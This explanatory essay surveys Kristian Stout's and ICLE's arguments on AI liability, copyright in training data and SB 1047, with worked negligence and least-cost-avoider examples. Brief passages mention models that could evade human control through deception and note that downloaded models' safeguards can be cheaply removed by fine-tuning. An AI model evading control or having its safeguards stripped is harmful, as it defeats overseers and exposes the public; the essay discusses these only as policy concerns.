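# Kristian Stout on AI liability and the regulation of frontier models

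## Who Kristian Stout is and where his argument starts

Kristian Stout is a lawyer and the director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group in Portland, Oregon. Since 2023 he has argued, in filings to US agencies and in articles, that artificial intelligence should be governed mostly by existing law. He thinks courts and the regulators of particular industries should deal with injuries as they appear, under general rules on carelessness, defective products, fraud and discrimination. He opposes licences for AI developers and statutes that presume whole classes of AI to be dangerous. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Some of his opponents want developers to prove that these models are safe before releasing them.

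### Career and main texts

Stout came to law from technology. According to his ICLE biography, *Kristian Stout*, he worked as a web developer and as chief technology officer of SendAFrame.com, then lectured in the computer science department at Rutgers University, where he also earned his law degree. He has served on the Federal Communications Commission's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee and chaired a working group on asset forfeiture for the New Jersey advisory committee to the US Commission on Civil Rights. At ICLE he covers competition and telecommunications as well as AI.

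His first long text on AI was a filing that he and five co-authors signed in June 2023. *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, Albrecht and colleagues, 2023) answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In March 2024 Stout alone wrote the next filing to the NTIA, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, 2024), on models whose trained parameters anyone can download. That month he also published a blog post, *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*. Later in 2024 he signed a coalition letter against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. In September ICLE commented on draft guidance about the misuse of AI from the standards agency NIST. The group's website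 names no authors for *Comments on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (ICLE, 2024), but Stout later cited it as "Stout et al."

In March 2025 he advised the White House on its AI Action Plan in Stout (2025), *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, again as sole author. In May he wrote *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), backing a federal moratorium on state AI laws. ICLE's July 2025 brief on the AI Action Plan points readers to two more of his pieces, on the patchwork of state laws and on the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In October he joined Eric Fruits and Ben Sperry in comments to the White House science office, which ICLE (2025) summed up as a case for "strategic forbearance".

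In those October 2025 comments, ICLE describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation that applies law and economics, the study of legal rules through the costs and incentives they create, to public policy. "Nonpartisan" refers to a group's relation to political parties, not to the companies whose regulation it discusses. Stout and his co-authors do not name ICLE's funders in either NTIA filing.

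### Negligence, strict liability and ex ante rules

Much of the argument concerns when the law should act. Negligence and strict liability both apply after harm has occurred. Under negligence, the person who caused the harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before any harm occurs, such as getting a licence or running a safety test, and a firm that skips the test has broken the rule even if nobody is hurt.

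To decide what counts as reasonable care, American lawyers often use the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant owed a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would have prevented and L the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could have run a $40,000 test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000,000, or $100,000. Since $40,000 is less than $100,000, leaving out the test was negligent. Had the test cost $150,000, the developer could have left it out and owed nothing in negligence. Under strict liability it would still owe the $10 million if the loss came.

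Stout contrasts this case-by-case weighing with the EU AI Act. He objects that the Act presumes "systemic risk" from the scale of a general-purpose model, without considering how likely or severe the harm is in a given use. Courts have the advantage when someone can estimate the probability and size of the loss. But when a harm has no precedent, a judge has no better figures than a legislator until the loss has happened.

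Stout's preferred liability rule has changed. In 2023, Stout and colleagues suggested that NTIA examine how strict liability or product liability might work for AI, because it would put responsibility on developers and assure consumers of recourse. By September 2024, ICLE was calling strict liability "particularly ill-suited" to large parts of the field. It asked instead for a duty of care that courts would shape case by case, based on how much control each party had.

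### One word for many technologies

In their 2023 comments, Stout and five colleagues first object that the definition in NTIA's request is so broad that it could cover virtually all software. Large language models, which generate text, differ from the diffusion models that generate images, and a recommender system may run on fairly basic statistics. The comments call grouping all of these under one legal category regulatory overaggregation. They cite Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who argued in 1996 that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse". Contract law already covers the sale of horses and tort law covers injuries from their kicks, so a separate course or code on horses would add little. The comments also cite the Obama administration's 2011 decision not to regulate nanotechnology as a single thing. Officials chose to look at how a given tool changed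 the risks and benefits of a given application, because they could infer little from the small scale alone.

Privacy is the authors' example of a category that is too wide. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy as a right "to be let alone", something close to property in one's own image and information. That idea covers posting someone's intimate pictures without consent, but it misses the distress and the damage to reputation. It fits even less well when bounty hunters get a person's phone location data, because the danger is stalking and physical violence. For intellectual property, by contrast, US legislators wrote separate statutes for copyright, patents and so on, each with its own rights and remedies, and courts still borrow ideas across these fields.

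The contrast is a good argument for separate rules for separate harms. It is a weaker argument for relying on existing rules, because copyright and patent statutes are themselves special legislation, passed because ordinary property and contract law did not give authors and inventors what Congress wanted them to have. Overaggregation is also no objection to a statute aimed at one narrow danger. Stout accepts this for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which he calls an obvious subject for regulatory control. He objects to the next item in the Biden administration's 2023 order, models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", because he thinks almost any general-purpose system could fit the phrase. In ICLE's *Kristian Stout Cited in App Developer Magazine on AI Executive Order*, he would likewise treat AI as a national security issue only where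 it genuinely is one.

### Harmful uses and existing law

Stout and colleagues think "AI" is the wrong category for the law to target, so they focus on what people do with the tool. They compare AI to the camera. Someone seeing a camera for the first time could imagine a vast range of abuses, yet a single accountability code for cameras would be absurd. The law forbids secret filming because it invades privacy, and when a thief photographs a house before breaking in, the crime is the burglary. They apply the same reasoning to a European proposal to ban predictive policing tools, asking whether the harm is in the AI or in the practice if the police could get 80% of the same result with public data and spreadsheets.

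They rely on the precedent of *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the Betamax case of 1984. The plaintiffs argued that Sony was liable for copyright infringement because customers used its Betamax recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, a defence to infringement. It also held that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying, since the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Copyright owners could still sue people who copied illegally, and the government created no licensing scheme for recorders. The authors allow for exceptions such as switchblades and throwing stars, which many jurisdictions ban outright because lawmakers judged that people had little lawful reason to own them.

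The Betamax precedent fits a downloadable model better than a chatbot. Sony had no further involvement with a recorder after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers processes every request and can refuse one or quickly change the system. ICLE's later test, which considers how much control the developer has, would treat downloadable models and hosted chatbots differently.

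The authors conclude from the examples of the camera and the recorder that lawmakers should consider new controls only where an AI technology causes a new kind of harm, or one that falls outside existing law. NTIA would catalogue AI technologies so that courts and regulators have a usable taxonomy when a tangible harm occurs. Stout's article for the Washington Legal Foundation applies this rule to two familiar complaints. He writes that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, though the authorities may need more money to pursue it at scale, and that a biased hiring algorithm is a matter for civil rights law.

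The rule depends on a judgement about what AI is likely to do. In 2023 Stout and colleagues described the AI systems of the time as "essentially just advanced prediction engines", nowhere near human-level general intelligence, and rejected the fear of a hostile superintelligence as a basis for regulation. They conceded that they might have to revisit this as the technology progressed. By 2025 Stout was setting aside the question of how probable existential risks are and arguing that Congress rather than the states should handle them, because they concern national security and foreign policy.

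### Regulation as a discovery process

Somebody still has to notice when existing law leaves a gap. In his 2024 filing, Stout took up an answer from two legal scholars, Justin (Gus) Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne. Manne founded ICLE and co-wrote the 2023 comments. In *Regulating into Uncertainty* (2020), Hurwitz and Manne ask why agencies should write rules at all if they may write only those that Congress tells them to write. In a later article, *Pigou's Plumber* (2024), they argue that agencies are valuable because they can use regulation to generate information that nobody had when the statute passed.

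Stout adapts the idea to AI. In his version, an agency should state how it will use information and what it expects to find before it collects any. It should then gather data continuously and revise its rules as results come in, whereas existing agencies tend to report to Congress only when an emergency prompts them. It should also stay open to the possibility that Congress misunderstood the problem. One tool is the regulatory sandbox, in which developers test a product in controlled conditions, under a regulator's supervision, before wider release. Stout also mentions public databases of AI incidents and standardised reports on how systems perform. His working example is Open Loop, a Meta programme that assesses whether companies can understand and apply NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and whether the framework helps them find and manage risks. Such a trial can improve the guidance,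 but Meta has a stake in the outcome.

The proposal fits awkwardly with two of Stout's other positions. Agencies learn a good deal from what firms must tell them, but in the same filing he objects to the Biden order's reporting requirements because small developers might keep their projects secret to avoid the cost. *Pigou's Plumber* also recommends treating regulations as natural experiments, which require comparing places or periods with different rules. AI laws in the fifty states provide that variety, but Stout wants a moratorium on them. He answers that such experiments are worth less when firms pay heavily to comply with many regimes at once, and when a state's law has effects beyond its borders.

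### Courts, delay and deepfakes

A defender of liability can answer the usual objection, that courts are slow and act only after an injury, by arguing that liability also works in advance. A developer facing a 1% chance of a $10 million judgment has an expected loss of $100,000, so it will buy a $40,000 test without being told to. This holds only if the developer expects victims to trace the harm to it and could pay the judgment. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so for its owners the same 1% risk is an expected loss of only $10,000, less than the price of the test.

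Stout points to pressure from outside the courts. He says developers have every incentive to find and fix their mistakes, and the market's reaction gives them another. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, including ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google switched off the feature while it worked on a fix, and Stout cites a press report that the company had lost $96 billion in market value. But anyone who typed a request could see those errors, and they embarrassed Google itself. Developers face much less pressure over harms that stay hidden or fall on people who aren't customers.

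Reliance on courts can also discourage the innovation Stout wants to protect. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) model courts that make errors, so firms cannot predict what they will owe and some never enter the market. If the firms' activity is worth more to society than to the firms, society can benefit from setting safety standards in advance and letting compliance count in a firm's favour when someone sues. Stout tends to see ex ante rules as a burden on new entrants, but in this model a clear standard can enable them to enter.

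Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, are one test of the claim that existing law was enough. Stout and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a victim could already sue for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress or unjust enrichment. Federal trademark law forbids false endorsements, and a victim who owned the copyright in the original picture could sue for infringement. They judged many state bills on deepfakes unnecessary and potentially counterproductive.

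Congress still passed a new law. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The older remedies had left a gap, although a new statute alone doesn't prove that, since legislators also pass laws to be seen acting. Each remedy was a civil claim that the victim had to bring against a maker who was often anonymous, while the picture kept circulating. Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for users' posts, blocked most such claims against the platform. Copyright law did let an owner demand removal, but the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it.

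The 2023 claim was therefore too strong, but Congress closed the gap much as Stout's rule would recommend, with a statute that addresses one harm and treats real and synthetic images alike. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* links to a report that state digital-replica legislation in 2026 also expands the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The six authors would have left the courts to decide whether the company that built the image generator should also pay. In February 2026, 32 months after their filing, National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* described courts and regulators as still working out whether and how to apply liability standards to AI tools. Its first example was *St. Clair*, a new lawsuit over deepfake images.

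## Who should pay when AI causes harm, and who should be paid for training data

Stout developed much of his view of liability while working on online platforms, before he applied it to AI. In 2021 he, Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry wrote ICLE's *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a paper on Section 230. The statute protects an online service from being treated as the speaker or publisher of what its users post, and it also protects the service when it moderates those posts. Stout and his co-authors object that the first protection now shields platforms from liability for almost all the harm their users do.

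### Platforms and the duty of care

Outside the internet, courts sometimes hold a business liable for wrongs that other people commit when the business is the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. A hotel may have to pay after a burglary, for example, because it can mend a broken lock for less than its guests would spend guarding their rooms. Section 230 bars this kind of claim against platforms, even when the victim cannot find the user responsible. Manne, Stout and Sperry think that is a mistake because the usual restraints on bad behaviour are weaker online. Social disapproval, fear of retaliation and the threat of a lawsuit all matter less to someone who is anonymous. Posts also spread quickly, and the people who pass one on may do more damage than its author.

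The authors would keep the immunity only for platforms that take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable illegal or wrongful conduct by their users. They would treat defamation more leniently, making a platform liable only if it left up a post it knew, or should have known, was defamatory. Reasonable care would depend on a platform's size and users, so a start-up would not have to do as much as YouTube.

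They concede that an open-ended duty of care could produce more lawsuits than most platforms could survive, since even a winning defendant has legal bills. They therefore add procedural safeguards, set out in ICLE's *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* (2021). A standard-setting body, authorised by the Federal Trade Commission or another agency, would certify moderation practices for each industry. A platform sued over a user's post could file its certified practices as a "certified answer", and in most cases the judge would then dismiss the claim. To avoid dismissal, the plaintiff would need specific evidence that the platform had not followed those practices, should have known of the harm and had failed to stop it. The agency's role would expire after a time, leaving the courts to develop the law.

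This would involve more government administration than Stout wants for AI. ICLE's later comments on AI adopt the duty of care but not the certified safe harbour, even though AI developers could also face many weak claims.

The reform would lead to the removal of some lawful speech, because platforms would remove more than they have to in order to avoid liability. Manne, Sperry and Stout deliberately call this loss "censorship" in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2023), the journal version of the paper. They accept that a reader who gives speech more weight could reasonably reject their plan. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, published a reply by Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman. Cox commends Manne, Sperry and Stout for not wanting platforms to be liable for third-party speech in general, but argues that "should have known" is too subjective a test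 for the amount of material platforms handle. His objection is strongest for defamation, since a moderator usually can't tell from a post whether an accusation is true.

The least-cost avoider principle doesn't settle who should pay, either. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, uses it to argue that significant responsibility for harmful content belongs with actors other than the platforms. He and Stout's group both accept the principle but differ in their estimates of who can prevent which harms at what cost.

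### The least-cost avoider in AI

In its September 2024 comments to NIST, ICLE cited the 2021 paper and applied the same principle to AI to support a duty of care for developers. ICLE criticized NIST's draft for concentrating on the company that first trains a model. Other firms supply the data, adapt the model or build it into a product, and one of them may be better placed to prevent a given harm.

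Suppose a model sometimes gives wrong drug doses, and a hospital's use of it carries an expected loss of $100,000. The developer could prevent the loss by retraining the model for $60,000, or the hospital could prevent it for $5,000 by having a pharmacist check each dose. Both precautions cost less than the expected loss, so a court that applied the Hand formula only to the developer would find it negligent. But the hospital's check would save society $95,000 on net, and retraining only $40,000, so the hospital is the least-cost avoider. If the law made the developer pay for the harm, the two could still agree that the hospital would do the checking. Without an agreement, the developer would spend $55,000 more than necessary to prevent the loss.

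The answer changes when many firms use the same model. If 20 hospitals each needed a $5,000 check, they would spend $100,000 in total, while one $60,000 retraining would protect all 20. The developer is the cheaper avoider when there are more than 12 hospitals. Foundation models serve thousands of businesses, so the principle can favor holding the original developer liable more often than ICLE's comments suggest. It favors holding the deploying firm liable when the danger comes from something only that firm knows, such as which patients have failing kidneys.

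### Strict liability for products and for models

ICLE's two sets of comments differ on strict liability. In 2023 ICLE recommended only that NTIA study strict or product liability for AI, but the reasons it gave favour adopting such liability. In 2024 it considered strict liability a poor fit for "vast swathes of the AI ecosystem".

One way to reconcile the texts is to separate finished products from foundation models. The 2023 text treats the finished product as the right level of analysis, on the grounds that a user whose product malfunctions cares about the malfunction, not which algorithm is inside. The 2024 comments allow that a "product developer" might sometimes bear presumptive liability but object to applying that rule in advance to every foundation model. On this reading, a company selling an AI medical device could face strict liability while the supplier of the underlying model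 owed only reasonable care.

This removes most of the conflict. American product liability also leaves a smaller gap than its name suggests, because in many states a claim about a product's design depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer. But the distinction is hard to apply to a company that trains a foundation model and sells it to the public as a chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The two texts also differ on what courts should do. The 2023 text acknowledges a case for a predictable regime, and a duty of care that judges work out case by case is less predictable than a rule that the seller always pays.

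### Losses too large for any firm to pay

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To prove negligence, a victim must usually name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer pays nothing for a danger it chose to create. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay, which would give it a reason to do safety research or delay a release.

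Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the firm is worth. A developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage creates an expected loss of $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). But the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $5 million (0.001 × $5 billion). It will therefore skip a $20 million precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution would save society an expected $30 million after its cost.

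Weil's remedy is punitive damages after near misses, accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident. A $1.5 billion award after that accident would add $15 million to the $5 million the firm already expected to pay. The $20 million precaution would then be worth buying, and the firm could afford the award.

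The remedy works only if a smaller, more likely accident comes before the catastrophe. If the smaller accident were as rare as the disaster, at 0.1%, the award would have to be $15 billion, three times what the firm is worth. American law is also an obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards should exceed nine times the compensation, and here the ratio would be 150 to 1. Weil's plan would therefore need new doctrine. ICLE's 2023 and 2024 comments offer no alternative, since neither deals with losses larger than a developer's assets.

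Ketan Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models. One economic argument for negligence is that developers collect only part of the benefit their models create. A model might be worth $100 million to society, earn its developer $10 million, and cause $30 million of harm that no reasonable care would prevent. Under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it, and society would lose a net gain of $70 million. Under negligence a careful developer would release it. The victims would then bear the $30 million, and the argument weakens as the possible harm grows. Negligence also doesn't give a firm that can't pay damages a reason to take more care, since the developer in Weil's problem would skip the precaution under either rule.

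Kathryn Spier and Rory Van Loo, who write about platform liability, dispute the common assumptions that market incentives are enough to keep firms careful and that liability must chill innovation. Customers rarely leave a company over harm to bystanders, and the company may earn money from the users who cause that harm. Liability can also encourage inventions that make a product safer. A firm that expects to pay $100,000 a year for accidents has a reason to develop a $20,000 filter, which it would not have if the victims bore the cost. Stout largely agrees about platforms. His 2021 paper rests on the view that market pressure and lawsuits against users don't deter enough harm. He has put more faith in market pressure when writing about AI developers, for example by citing Google's losses over Gemini's images.

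### Courts and legislatures in 2025 and 2026

American judges have so far fitted AI into existing legal categories. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after a journalist's ChatGPT query returned a false statement that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. She reasoned that blaming OpenAI simply for running a system that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

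In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component. Her ruling comes close to ICLE's distinction between products and models, but it shows that the supplier of a model may still face product liability. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective. Stout relies on courts to define the duty of care, but they can do so only in cases that reach a judgment.

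Legislators have mostly adjusted the rules for such suits. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care. California also lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for breaches of a 2025 safety law. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones.

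### Fair use and training data

Copyright owners are the largest group already demanding payment from AI companies, and Stout is less friendly to developers on this issue. In October 2023 Stout, Manne and Emily Corbeille advised the US Copyright Office that existing law might not allow training on copyrighted work without permission. Training involves copying, so developers rely on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A use does better on the first factor if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

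OpenAI had argued that training is transformative because people read books for enjoyment, while a computer extracts patterns from them. ICLE thought this argument weakened the company's case, since the system is trained on a work to learn what makes its expression appealing. It compared OpenAI to an art student, who may not pirate a textbook just because the student's later paintings will be original. It also cited *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an appeals court rejected a fair use defence from an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their research. Search engines had won similar cases, but their thumbnails and snippets helped people find the original. ICLE was assessing how courts might rule, and accepted that there were reasonable arguments for the opposite result.

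They did not want copyright to stop AI. Their solution draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that when bargaining is expensive, it matters a great deal who the law first gives a right to. Suppose a developer would pay $20 to train on a book and its author would accept $5. Both would gain from a deal, but it won't happen if finding the author and drawing up a licence costs $50. A rule requiring consent in advance, or opt-in, would multiply that cost by millions of works. They therefore thought that an opt-out, under which developers may use a work unless its owner objects, "may strike the right balance". They also suggested paying creators when a system produces something, instead of when it trains. An artist who agreed to let users select his or her style could receive a royalty each time. A federal right of publicity would give creators a right they could sell.

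The European Union already has an opt-out. Its 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those reservations and publish a summary of their training data. In *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, Stout (2024) wrote that these rules protect European owners better for now but could lock in the current relationship between owners and developers. He thought American law might do better in the long run because Congress could adjust it to encourage new markets. He also warned that too much attention to training could lead to unproductive negotiations. His criticism is slightly at odds with the 2023 submission, which leaned towards an opt-out, so his objection must be to the rigidity of the European version. He doesn't show that Congress would revise a copyright statute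 more readily than the EU would.

The first American rulings on large language models went against his reading of fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both brought by writers. Bruni's *Training on Trial* (2026) says both judges held that training on lawfully acquired works was fair use, but differed over pirated copies and market harm. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz*, found the training highly transformative and likened it to teaching children to write. Neither judge accepted that writers could count lost fees for training licences as market harm, although the ICLE authors had argued that they could.

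They were closer to right about piracy. Alsup treated Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books as a separate act and held that it was not fair use. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025), Anthropic then settled for up to $1.5 billion, mainly because of that ruling. The example of the art student fits both parts of the decision, because a student is liable for pirating a textbook but owes the author nothing more for learning from a purchased copy.

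In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that other authors might win by proving market dilution, the loss of sales to a flood of AI-written books of the same kind. The Copyright Office has endorsed this theory. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, criticizes it as untested, because the competing books would not infringe anyone's copyright. The article argues for judging each output separately and treating the development of the model as transformative.

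Copyright owners won the first AI copyright appeal on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions. The trial judge had found this use "not transformative" because Ross was building a competing tool, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling supports Stout's doubts, but only for a different kind of system. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that Ross's software did not generate text, the summaries were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this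 was not a generative AI case, and that lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with the copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

Some companies have begun to bargain much as ICLE hoped. In November 2025 Warner Music Group settled its lawsuit against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and agreed to license recordings to it. The companies said that artists could choose whether to let Suno's users use their names, voices and likenesses. They agreed to this without a federal right of publicity, under pressure from a copyright suit whose outcome neither side could predict. But a record company can license thousands of songs in one contract, while authors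 who hold their own rights would still need a collective organisation to negotiate for them. Without one, the cost of finding each author would again exceed the value of the licence.

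## Whether to regulate before harm occurs

Damages and royalties can settle a dispute only after someone has suffered a loss that a court can measure. Many of Stout's opponents worry about losses that no later payment could compensate for, so they want regulation before the harm occurs. In 2023 he answered them mainly by claiming that nobody had built anything capable of such harm.

### Prediction engines and extinction

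In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later ICLE told the NTIA that such rhetoric was "irresponsible". Stout and his five co-authors argued that the models of the day only predicted text or pixels, and thought nobody was likely to reach general intelligence by accident, "by plugging a few thousand prediction engines into one another". They also expected doomsday headlines to exhaust the public and reduce support for legal changes when real harms arrived.

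OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading companies, were trying to build general intelligence on purpose, which the argument about accidents did not account for. The term "prediction engine" also describes how developers train a model rather than what the trained model can do. Training for prediction can produce other abilities, because a system that can track what a program does will better predict the program's next line.

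ICLE also argued that caution can harm people. Under the precautionary principle, a government may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it dangerous. ICLE cited a study of Japan after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. A regulator that counted only the accidents it prevented would miss those deaths.

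The example is awkward for ICLE because Japan closed the reactors after a disaster, and better precautions at Fukushima might have prevented both the accident and the shutdown. Japan also withdrew a power supply that people already relied on for heating, whereas a required safety test delays a product that nobody uses yet. The study is a good reason to consider the harms of a safety rule, but the benefits could still be greater.

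The 2023 authors left room to revisit their dismissal of superintelligence, and the technology has since progressed a great deal. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour, compared with a few seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and developers have released stronger models since. Most of the tasks involved software, and the measure requires only a 50% success rate. Still, an hour of skilled work is well beyond what "essentially just advanced prediction engines" suggests, so the phrase is no longer a good reason to leave these systems unregulated.

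Longer time horizons don't show that extinction is likely. Stout could also reply that misuse such as breaking into a computer network is already a crime, so the harm isn't new. But criminal law deters people who expect to be caught, and it would do less if AI let many more people carry out skilled attacks. Unlike a lawsuit, a safety test can also warn of danger before anyone is hurt.

General-purpose models also complicate the distinction Stout drew in March 2024 between high-risk and low-risk uses. He accepted controls on help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and proposed impact assessments, ethical reviews and continuous monitoring for high-risk uses such as policing and the military. He considered chatbots low-risk and thought regulators worried about weapons should look at systems designed to develop them. But a general-purpose chatbot may be able to help with weapons or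 hacking even though nobody designed it to, and sorting systems by intended use would still class it as low-risk.

In his 2025 article on pre-emption, Stout neither repeated nor withdrew the 2023 dismissal. He left existential risks to Congress without suggesting what it should do about them.

### SB 1047 and the coalition letter

In 2024, California came close to regulating frontier models before harm occurred. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test for dangerous abilities and be able to shut the models down. It targeted "critical harms", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. Stout and nine others, mostly from free-market policy groups, signed a letter, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, that raised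 four objections to the bill. The legislature amended the bill heavily before passing it.

The signatories' first objection was that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse a model. The June 2024 text required less. It offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could give "reasonable assurance" that a planned model would have no hazardous capability. Developers who couldn't give that assurance could still train the model, but had to follow the safety rules. But the signatories were right about the timing, because the developer had to judge a model that did not yet exist and allow for later changes by other people. In *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this confusing and quoted the state Chamber of Commerce calling it "a perpetual catch-22". The committee's amendments removed the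 exemption.

By the time both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August, its standard was reasonable care. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out to the bill's critics that this standard does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe or to prevent every harm. It is the ordinary test of negligence, and within weeks ICLE itself was recommending a duty of care for AI developers. The bill also reserved its main civil penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

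This still differed from ICLE's position, because developers would have had to write the plan, run the tests and hire an auditor even if nobody was ever hurt, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce those duties. A good safety plan would have been evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. The 2021 plan for online platforms that Stout co-wrote was more favorable to defendants, since following certified practices would usually have ended the case.

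The second objection, to the cost of compliance, still partly applied to the final bill. The bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency that would have charged developers fees, but it required an annual outside audit, an annual statement signed by a senior officer, and a report on any safety incident within 72 hours. The signatories predicted that such costs would discourage start-ups, though they gave no estimate. The rules would have affected few start-ups, because they covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one (training an existing model further).

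The third objection, to the threshold itself, still applied almost in full to the final bill. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at the prices when training began. Suppose one company's training run just passes 10^26 operations and costs $105 million. If prices then fall by 10%, a competitor can repeat the run for $94.5 million, and its model would not be covered. The signatories called this "nonsensical". The final bill let an agency change the number of operations from 2027, but allowed the dollar figure to rise only with inflation. The Assembly committee had already acknowledged that legislators might need to revise the dollar figure if prices fell. It also accepted that models above 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous.

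Measuring training size also misses some improvements to models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes companies improving their models by giving them more computing power while they answer, which doesn't add to the count of training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of particular models. That would avoid the problem of the identical $94.5 million model if both companies were large.

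Finally, the signatories objected that the bill amounted to a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But a developer still had to consider how other people might modify a model, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Modifying a model takes little effort. The committee cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 new examples. The committee estimated that those examples contained about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of the original training data.

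Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its safeguards. If those safeguards were blocking a dangerous ability, reasonable care might have meant never publishing the model. The objection holds for such models but few others, because the bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

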